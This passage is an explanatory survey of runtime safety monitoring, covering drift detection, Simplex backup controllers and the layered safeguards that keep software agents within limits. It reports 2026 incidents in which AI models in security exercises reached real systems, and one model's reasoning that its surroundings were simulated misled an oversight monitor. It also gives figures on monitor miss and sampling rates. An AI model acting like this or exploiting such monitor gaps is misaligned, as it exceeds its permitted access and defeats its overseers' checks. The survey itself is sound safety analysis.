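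Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens later sets. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss. In the paper's tests on share prices, the fixed method failed to maintain coverage for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to its target.

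This version needs no assumption about how the data change, but it guarantees the error rate only over the long run. With these settings and a starting value of 0.1, the average error rate after T predictions is within 181/T of the target. It could therefore be as high as 28 per cent after 1,000 predictions and 12 per cent after 10,000. The errors may also cluster in one foggy evening. If α_t falls below zero, which takes 23 consecutive misses from the starting value, the range includes every possible distance. That range is always correct but useless for steering, although it indicates that the rover's estimates have become unreliable.

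A larger step size adapts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more. Later methods, such as one described in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), run several step sizes at once and favour those that have recently done well. All of these methods need the true answer soon after each prediction. The rover can get it by measuring the distance again as it gets closer, but a hospital may wait months for a diagnosis.

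Reweighting is an alternative that doesn't require correct answers for the new inputs. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble those inputs. Gibbs and Candès explain that it works only if developers can accurately estimate how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and if the relationship between inputs and correct answers hasn't changed.

### Testing for gradual drift

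A novelty score is computed for one input at a time, so it can miss a slow change in which no single input looks unusual, such as the rover's images getting slightly darker each week as autumn comes. Drift tests instead compare a batch of recent inputs with a batch from training or early use.

One such test trains a classifier to tell the old batch from the new. If the batches come from the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. On 200 held-out images, half from each batch, guessing gives more than about 56 per cent accuracy only one time in twenty, so developers might set the alarm threshold there. A monitor that runs this test every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. Other tests compare the averages of the model's features, or the share of inputs in each of several ranges. Developers can detect smaller changes with larger batches, but these take longer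 to collect.

A statistically clear change may also be harmless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Three standard drift tests raised an alarm for all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Its correlation with the test results was at most 0.19. An operator relying on those tests could not have told which models to switch off, although eight tasks from one period are a small sample.

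Methods that try to predict directly how much accuracy a model will lose when its data change are not yet dependable. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them on 29 datasets and found that they work for some changes, such as artificially corrupted images, but not for the full variety of real ones.

Drift tests on inputs also miss changes in what the inputs mean. If the factory starts using a yellow line to mark a no-go area instead of a route, the rover's images stay the same but the right action changes. Only feedback on the rover's actions, or a message from the factory, would reveal this.

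### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the operating conditions, and a detector catches 95 per cent of these while raising false alarms on 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are outside and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9 per cent.

This example assumes a better detector than the output-based scores that Li and colleagues tested. Those scores had the same false-alarm rate but caught fewer than 40 per cent of novel images, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. Benchmarks tend to hide this problem because they often measure the probability that a detector ranks a novel input above a familiar one, which does not depend on how rare novel inputs are.

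Errors were much more common in the runway study by Dario and colleagues, where the model was wrong on 20 per cent of ordinary test images. False alarms were still a problem:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model's errors caught | Images rejected although the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated conditions | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| Image statistics | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| Internal features | 11% | 20% | 7% |
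| All three | 41% | 48% | 31% |

Rejecting 41 per cent of the images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors, so the combined monitors were only slightly better than chance at finding them. This comparison is a little unfair to the first two monitors, which are meant to detect unapproved or unusual conditions rather than errors. But an aircraft that cannot use its runway detector on two images in five still has a serious problem, and Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors are not yet ready for safety-critical use.

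The National Academies advise choosing a threshold that catches essentially all departures from the operating conditions at an acceptable rate of false alarms. For half the alarms in the first example to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without the system missing more departures. A stricter threshold alone cannot achieve this, because it would also make the system miss more departures.

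Combining evidence can make alarms more reliable. If the rover raises an alarm only when three successive images exceed the threshold, and the errors are independent, it still catches 86 per cent of departures, and about 87 per cent of its alarms are correct. But successive images usually share the same glare or dirty lens, so their errors are not independent. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, therefore gives better confirmation than another image from the same camera.

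The right threshold also depends on how the system responds to an alarm. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) describes a car that slows down and takes more pictures when its uncertainty is high. Such a car can tolerate many more false alarms than one that makes an emergency stop on a freeway.

People can tolerate even fewer false alarms. A detector that checks ten camera pictures a second, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would interrupt an operator about every two seconds. In the first example, an operator who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98 per cent of the time, but would miss every real departure. Developers therefore need to estimate what share of alarms will be correct, given how often they expect departures in use, and share that estimate with the people who receive the alarms.

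Making a warning less intrusive reduces the annoyance of false alarms, but it also makes a real warning easier to miss. In 2024 Tesla changed its alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the sound. NHTSA asked Tesla about this change in July 2026, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report.

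## How can a trusted backup keep an unproven controller safe?

An alarm helps only if it comes while the system can still avoid the harm. If the rover detects a wall 5 metres ahead while travelling at 10 metres per second, it will crash, because it needs 10 metres to stop. The Simplex architecture hands control to a simple backup controller while the backup can still prevent the harm, so the main controller can be a neural network that nobody has proved safe. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's authors.

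The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. For a rover approaching a wall, it contains every combination of speed and distance at which braking will stop the rover before it reaches the wall. A rover 2 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second is outside the region because no controller can now prevent the collision, even though the rover has not yet broken its behaviour limit.

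A decision module chooses between the two controllers. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial led from the US Air Force, give the procedure for each step:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If that state is in the recoverable region, the system carries out the action.
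4. Otherwise, the system carries out the backup controller's action instead.

The safety argument requires that the system starts in the recoverable region, that every state in the region respects the behaviour limit, and that the backup's actions always keep the system in the region once it is there. The decision module approves the main controller's action only after checking that the next state is in the region. Otherwise the backup acts, and the next state is still in the region. The system therefore stays in the region at every step and never breaks its limit.

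This argument does not depend on how the main controller works. It holds even if the controller is a neural network that outputs random numbers, and developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

### The braking calculation

The decision module has to look ahead because the main controller can make things worse during a single step. Let v be the rover's speed, b its braking, a the most the main controller can accelerate and T the length of a step. The backup must take over when the distance to the obstacle is less than

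vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b.

At 10 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², the rover needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the main controller accelerates at 2 m/s² for a step of 0.1 seconds, the rover covers 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.2² / 10 = 10.40 metres to stop, so the switch must come at about 11.4 metres.

If the rover is 11.5 metres away from the obstacle, the main controller may accelerate for one more step. The rover is then 10.49 metres away, and the backup can still brake and stop it with about 9 centimetres to spare. A module that only checked whether the rover could stop from its present position would let the main controller accelerate when the rover is 10.1 metres away, and the rover would then hit the obstacle at about 3.6 m/s despite full braking.

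### Finding the recoverable region

The rover's region follows from a school formula, but most systems are more complicated. One approach is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the backup is in control. If all states where the function is below some value respect the limit, those states form a recoverable region. Lyapunov functions are hard to find for complex systems, and *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that they are not easy to find for learned controllers either, which is a reason to keep the backup simple.

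The alternative is to simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it brings the system to a known safe state, such as standing still. This avoids describing the whole region in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried both a calculated region and one set by experiment. Their first system was a pendulum that a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm. A small neural network was the main controller, and the backup corrected the pendulum in proportion to its error. They wrote the angles and their rates of change as a list x, and used a Lyapunov method to find a matrix P such that the backup could recover whenever

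xᵀPx < 1.

The backup took over when this index reached 1 and returned control only when it fell below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds stopped the two controllers from alternating rapidly. When a push drove the pendulum towards instability, the backup steadied it and then returned control to the network.

To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues checked the pendulum's current state instead of the predicted next one. They relied on the calculated region being much smaller than the true one. No failure occurred in their experiments, which is good evidence, but they acknowledge that this shortcut gives up the guarantee.

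Their second system was a real rover that followed a 20-metre corridor. Its wheels slid on the floor, so they set the braking zones by experiment. As obstacles got closer, the backup capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover. This prevented a collision with a wall even when the rover had been travelling at about 3 m/s. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

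Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They reasoned that the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depended on the network, which Simplex is supposed to treat as untrusted. In a simulated attack, they doubled the network's speed commands, which removed that limit. The rover still finished the course, but one successful run is little evidence of how often it would.

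### Shields and control barrier functions

Some systems move between separate states, as in a board game. A shield for such a system blocks any action that could lead to a violation, or replaces it with a safe one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields as enforcing rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "never enter a square that a forklift occupies".

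Suppose a factory yard has 100 squares, and the rover shares it with one forklift. Engineers first mark every state in which the two occupy the same square. They then mark every state in which each action the rover could take might lead to a marked state, depending on how the forklift moves, and repeat this step until they find no new states to mark. The unmarked states are the recoverable region, and the shield allows only actions certain to lead to one of them. One forklift gives 10,000 combinations of positions to check, and three give 100 million.

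A control barrier function suits systems that move continuously, and it corrects the main controller gradually where Simplex switches abruptly. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. If the main controller proposes u_main, the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_main‖² over the available actions u,

subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh.

The result is the smallest correction that meets the constraint. The constant γ is positive, so the closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and it never becomes negative. Hobbs and colleagues point out that every state in the region must have at least one available action that satisfies the constraint, or the guarantee fails.

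For the rover, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. With γ at 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the constraint becomes u ≤ h/2 − 5. At 24 metres the filter allows the full acceleration of 2 m/s². At 20 metres it allows none, at 16 metres it requires braking at 2 m/s², and at 10 metres it requires the maximum braking of 5 m/s². Simplex would have left the main controller in charge until 11.4 metres and then braked as hard as possible. If engineers raise γ to 5, the filter doesn't restrict the rover until 12.8 metres, but the braking then increases much more sharply.

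Smoother corrections are better for passengers and machinery, but the filter needs more computation and a model whose rates of change the engineers can calculate.

### Checking the backup during use

Engineers may have a backup that works well but cannot be proved safe, such as another neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) introduces an architecture that checks safety at every step instead of relying on a proof in advance. The main controller proposes one action, and the backup extends it into a complete plan. The plan must end in a state that the system can safely stay in for ever, such as parked, for a rover.

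The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, it replaces the stored plan. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old plan. The system then carries out the next action in the stored plan. For example, the rover might store "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a halt". If, after accelerating, the backup's next plan runs through a wall, the rover rejects it and starts braking, as the stored plan specifies.

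The system begins with a safe plan and replaces it only with plans that pass the check, so it always has a safe plan to follow. This holds even if the backup is faulty, provided the check is correct. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the main controller stays in charge throughout if it proposes only recoverable actions, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

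The test used simulated F-16 fighters that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The backup used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. The comparison system used these networks directly. The Black-Box version had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, three times the usual threshold for a near collision.

| Number of aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
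|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, and the Black-Box version let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended straight lines. With 15 aircraft, the Black-Box version produced a roundabout-like manoeuvre that nobody had programmed.

These results depend on an accurate simulator of the aircraft's motion and enough computing power. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it would cover only about 7 seconds of flight for each in the 2 seconds between decisions, so a real system would probably need faster or parallel computers.

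The method also worked for 12 simulated robots crossing a circle. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, but every robot still reached its target. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

### A backup with a service record

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects US F-16s from their pilots' errors in much the same way. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

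Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may include one later rescue. Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither page gives the number of missed or unnecessary recoveries. Before the system entered service, one set of flight tests produced about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

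This record shows that a simple backup can take over at the last moment in real flight. It includes no test of a learned main controller, although the same safety argument applies to a neural network and an unconscious pilot.

### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee covers a model of the system, and the real system may behave differently. If rain reduces the rover's braking from 5 to 3 m/s² and the backup takes over at 11.4 metres, the rover hits the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s. Engineers can plan for the worst braking they expect, but the backup then has to take over at 18.4 metres, even on dry days. Moving obstacles also change the calculation, since a person walking towards the rover at 1.5 m/s covers about 3 metres while it stops.

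A more general approach is to calculate every state the system might reach under a chosen range of disturbances, and to approve an action only if all those states are safe. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The guarantee covers only disturbances within the chosen range, so a range chosen for rain may not cover ice.

The decision module also needs information about the current state, because even a perfect braking formula is useless if the rover does not detect the obstacle. Perception Simplex, an earlier design that Bansal and colleagues build on, uses a laser-based detector with a proven range. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, it would detect every obstacle half a metre tall within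 20 metres. The rover could then safely travel at up to about 13.4 m/s, but it might not detect a shorter obstacle until it was too close to stop.

Auto GCAS depends on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Hobbs and colleagues write that its requirements forbid a recovery when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. During such a failure, the pilot has no automatic protection.

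Finally, the backup needs a safe action to take. A rover can park, but an F-16 must keep flying, so the starting plan for the simulated F-16s was to circle indefinitely. Because real aircraft run out of fuel, circling only gives people time to find another solution. The backup may also share parts with the main controller. Nesti and colleagues ran the two in isolated sections of one computer, so an attack on the neural network could not easily reach the backup. But both controllers drove the same motors, and the backup cannot stop a rover whose brakes have failed.

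### The cost of caution

Engineers can usually prove that recovery is possible in only part of the true recoverable region, so the backup sometimes takes over unnecessarily. Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, which Bansal and colleagues acknowledge can seriously reduce performance even when the learned component is working correctly.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot suggested that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false recovery, and so lose all its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

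Using several backups can also reduce unnecessary interventions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) combine the regions of several proven controllers and switch between the controllers. A rover too close to an obstacle to stop might still have room to swerve, so a proven steering controller would extend its recoverable region. They report that their system remained safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

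In Bansal and colleagues' design, when the main controller's action fails the check, the safety monitor sends back the limit the action would have broken, such as a maximum speed, and the main controller proposes another action. If this also fails, the backup takes over. The guarantee still holds because every action has either passed the check or come from the backup. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the main controller after a switch to the backup.

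They also let the safety monitor use lane boundaries from a learned detector, which certification standards prohibit. They argue that errors cannot spread between the lane detector and the obstacle detector if neither uses the other's output. But both detectors can use the same sensors, so a dirty lens could affect both at once.

### Extending the approach to foundation models

Developers can adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to many tasks. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex design for vehicles and drones that use such models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. A drone's model might interpret a camera image and help a planner choose a landing site. If the planner's action would break a safety constraint, a shield would block or change it. If the problem were more serious, a proven controller would make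 the drone hover or abandon the landing. The paper is a research agenda and does not report a test of the complete design.

The original safety argument still applies, since it makes no assumptions about the main controller. But in this proposal the foundation model also helps build the description of the world that the monitor checks. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor can check the description correctly and still approve a landing where the pedestrian is standing. Zheng and colleagues recognise this gap and propose that the description should record the evidence for its entries and how uncertain they are. The corridor rover avoided the problem because its monitor used only laser distances, but distances alone may not show whether a flat surface is a lawn or a pond.

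The limits are also harder to define. Engineers have to turn "select a safe landing site" into conditions that a monitor can measure. Some thresholds will come from tests, and Zheng and colleagues caution that such thresholds are not formal guarantees.

Both problems are worse for a software agent. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* contrasts shields, which usually enforce formal constraints on a system's state, with checks on an agent that manages cloud servers. That agent may make a change whose meaning is wrong, and a check on meaning can only be probabilistic. A software agent may also have no equivalent of braking, because no backup can retrieve a confidential file once the agent has sent it to the wrong person.

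## What keeps a language model or software agent within its limits?

Engineers can calculate a recoverable region for the rover from its speed, distance and braking, but they have no such calculation for a software agent. Suppose an employee asks it to "tidy up last year's purchasing files and send our supplier a summary of its orders". To build a shield like the rover's, engineers would have to mark the forbidden states and list the agent's possible actions.

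Designers can't mark which states are unsafe, because the harm depends on what the files are. The same delete command does no damage if a spreadsheet is a spare copy, but a lot if it is the only record of a contract. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement from the maker of the Claude language models, gives a similar example: sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one is a leak.

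Engineers also cannot list all the actions an agent might take. The shield for the rover and one forklift had 10,000 combinations of positions to check. With the 95 characters that a standard keyboard can type, there are more than 10⁵⁹ possible 30-character commands. Most of these are gibberish, but the agent can also write and run programs of any length.

Developers use several layers of protection, none of which comes with a proof that it will work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Restricting what the agent can access limits the damage, while most of the other layers make a failure less likely.

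| Layer | What it checks | When it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope stated in the instructions | Nothing, since it relies on the agent to comply | Before the agent chooses an action | Disobedience and forgetting |
| Least privilege | Which file or service the agent requests | At each request | The purpose of the request |
| Network isolation | The address of each connection | When the agent tries to connect | The meaning of the data |
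| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | The text of questions and answers | Before or during an answer | Effects outside the conversation |
| Review of single actions | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Before an action | What the files contain |
| Trajectory monitoring | The record of the run | During or after the run | Anything missing from the record |
| Human approval | Whatever the screen shows | Before an action | Consequences the screen leaves out |

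### Instructions, permissions and isolation

The employee's company starts by writing the limits into the agent's instructions. The agent must not delete anything outside the purchasing folder, and it may send the supplier only that supplier's own orders.

Explicit instructions can have a large effect. In an assessment of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic re-ran Claude Opus 4.7 from the point where the model had found a real company's system and mistaken it for part of a security exercise. The model acted against the system in about 69 per cent of re-runs. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed this rate (67 per cent). A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. The percentages would fit 48 re-runs of each version, and if that was the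 number, the true rate under the prohibition could still be up to 6 per cent.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), because a claim can be false, as it was in these incidents, where a configuration error had left internet access on. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped.

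Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires, which protects the company even if the agent ignores its instructions. For example, the agent's account might be able to open the purchasing folder but not the payroll. The company should also keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a note called *How we contain Claude across products*, quotes Anthropic's point that credentials that never enter an isolated environment can't leak from it.

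An agent with permission to delete purchasing files can delete the only copy of a contract as well as duplicates. People also widen permissions for convenience. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow practically any command, according to Anthropic.

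Isolation puts the agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and blocks every network connection not on an approved list. For this task, the list contains only the language model and the supplier's upload server. Willison trusts fixed rules like these far more than safeguards that rely on AI, because its answers can vary. However, someone has to set the rules correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that before its incidents it had relied largely on isolation alone, and it now advises testers to verify the sandbox before every security evaluation.

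An address list also can't show what a permitted upload contains. And a sandbox can hide the agent from the people guarding against it, because companies' security software can't monitor activity inside, Forkast News reports. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that containing something requires being able to see it.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

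Developers also run classifiers on the text that enters and leaves a language model. These are meant to detect harmful requests, such as a request for help with making a chemical weapon, even when they are disguised. The employee's request passes because nothing in it looks harmful.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19, and use 23.7 per cent more computing.

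Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* so that a classifier judges each answer together with the question, because some answers look innocent on their own. To save computing, a first classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. If the more accurate classifier uses 1 unit of computing per exchange, the first uses about a third of a unit and passes on about a tenth of the exchanges. The average is then 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The final version replaces the first classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra computing because it is a weighted sum of numbers that the language model already calculates as it writes.

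According to Anthropic, the redesigned system refused one in 2,000 harmless requests and added about 1 per cent to the computation required. It is less clear whether it also stops more attacks. Testers trying to break it found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

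A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months.

Agents also read text written by strangers. The supplier's order form could contain instructions planted to divert the agent from its task, an attack called prompt injection. Claude Code can scan what the agent reads and add a warning when it finds something suspicious. Anthropic commissioned an outside test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models with this and other safeguards on. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded with the safeguards off, so the test can't show how much the safeguards help.

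### Reviewing each action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a second model decides whether the agent may take a risky action. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without review. Most other actions go to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewing model evaluates it again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

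Adding the second look to the fast filter removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. On 10,000 real actions, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6 per cent with the filter alone to 17 per cent with both. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different.

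The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision, and leaves out the file contents so that instructions planted in them can't reach the reviewer. The reviewer performed worse when it received both the explanations and the file contents. But without them, it can't check where the agent got a name or a number.

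When the employee asks the agent to "tidy up", it first proposes to delete 400 old files. The reviewer blocks this because the request is too vague to authorise a deletion that nobody can undo. The agent receives the refusal and the reason, and moves the files to an archive instead. If the reviewer refused three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code would stop and ask a person.

The reviewer's main difficulty is judging consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used 128 scenarios based on routine jobs, such as restarting a service, and varied how specific the request was. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the request. Some of the actions that went beyond the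 request never reached the reviewer, but it missed 70.3 per cent of the ones that did. An AI model did the first round of labelling, and the scenarios don't represent ordinary use. Still, the gap between Anthropic's 17 per cent and this test's 70 per cent suggests that a miss rate depends heavily on which cases the testers choose.

### How acceptable steps add up

The agent now prepares the summary. It opens a spreadsheet of every supplier's orders, which it needs for the task. It copies the spreadsheet to the purchasing folder and filters the copy to show only this supplier's rows. It then proposes to upload the copy to the supplier's server.

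The agent's account permits the first two steps, and the server is on the approved list. The action reviewer, which doesn't receive the file's contents, finds that the upload matches the request. But a filter only hides rows, so the supplier could read its competitors' prices.

Action-level monitoring checks whether each step is allowed, while trajectory-level monitoring checks what the steps produce together. A trajectory-level monitor could, for example, connect a full spreadsheet at the start of a session with an upload at the end. OpenAI added such a monitor in 2026, after a long-running model had taken steps that could each look acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more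 of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity.

A live monitor has to decide quickly, often before the purpose of the agent's actions is clear. An offline monitor reads the record afterwards and can take longer, but it can't stop an action that has already happened. It may also read only a sample of the record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) lists sampling rates from 100 per cent of some internal traffic down to 25, 0.2 and 0.02 per cent of other kinds. If a monitor samples actions independently at 0.2 per cent, it has an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one action in a run of 100.

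### Asking a person

The employee may know things that no automated check does, such as which prices are confidential. But people who have to approve one command after another tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The company was making the case for its own product, and testers might have been more careful with their own code. It still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

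These results favour asking people fewer, more specific questions. If the trajectory monitor pauses the upload, the employee can be told that the file contains other suppliers' prices. Deciding whether to allow that upload is much easier than judging the fiftieth command of the day. The employee refuses, and the agent instead sends a new file with only this supplier's orders.

### Do the layers fail together?

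Suppose three layers each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

If all three layers miss the same dangerous actions, 10 per cent get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. Even a small overlap lets many more through than if the layers' errors were independent. Suppose 1 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three layers at once, perhaps because each layer relies on the same misleading file name, and the remaining errors are independent. Each layer still misses 10 per cent, but together they miss about 1.1 per cent, eleven times as many as if all their errors were independent.

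In Anthropic's study, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of those, so 110 would have passed both layers. If the two layers' errors had been independent, the number would have been about 100. The testers blocked 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Adding them to auto mode would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

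Safeguards that use different evidence are less likely to make the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe of the language model's internal activations and a separate text classifier worked better together than either did alone.

### Anthropic's test on its own incidents

An agent and its monitor can also make the same mistake. In three incidents in 2026, Claude models taking part in security exercises gained access to real systems. Anthropic later tested which of its safeguards would have caught these incidents.

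In testing, Anthropic's new live monitors, which block an attempt to leave the test environment before it takes effect, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them in response to the incidents, so this result doesn't show how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure. Classifiers for harmful computer-security requests would also have blocked all three incidents. They flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each record, even when they scored only the model's actions. But Anthropic doesn't use them in security exercises, because they flag so much legitimate work.

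The results for auto mode and the offline monitor were more mixed:

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident after the model described the harm |

Auto mode probably did badly on the internal research model because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode had been instructed not to block intended exercise activity. If an attack takes ten actions and the reviewer independently blocks 7 per cent of them, all ten get through about 48 per cent of the time. If it blocks 55 per cent, all ten get through about three times in 10,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a blocked agent can try something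 else.

The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it read the model's reasoning. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the monitor's input and left the user's messages, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of actions instead of 1 per cent.

Removing the reasoning from every monitor's input would cause monitors to miss other incidents. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. Developers could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when either raises an alarm. The two monitors together would have caught all three incidents, but developers would also have to deal with false alarms from both.

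## What should happen when a limit is crossed, and who decides?

Developers have to choose a system's fallback before a limit is crossed, because there is often no time to choose one afterwards. The system can decline to answer, continue with reduced function, stop completely, go back to an earlier version or hand over to a person. Each option can be safe or dangerous, depending on the circumstances.

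### What each fallback needs

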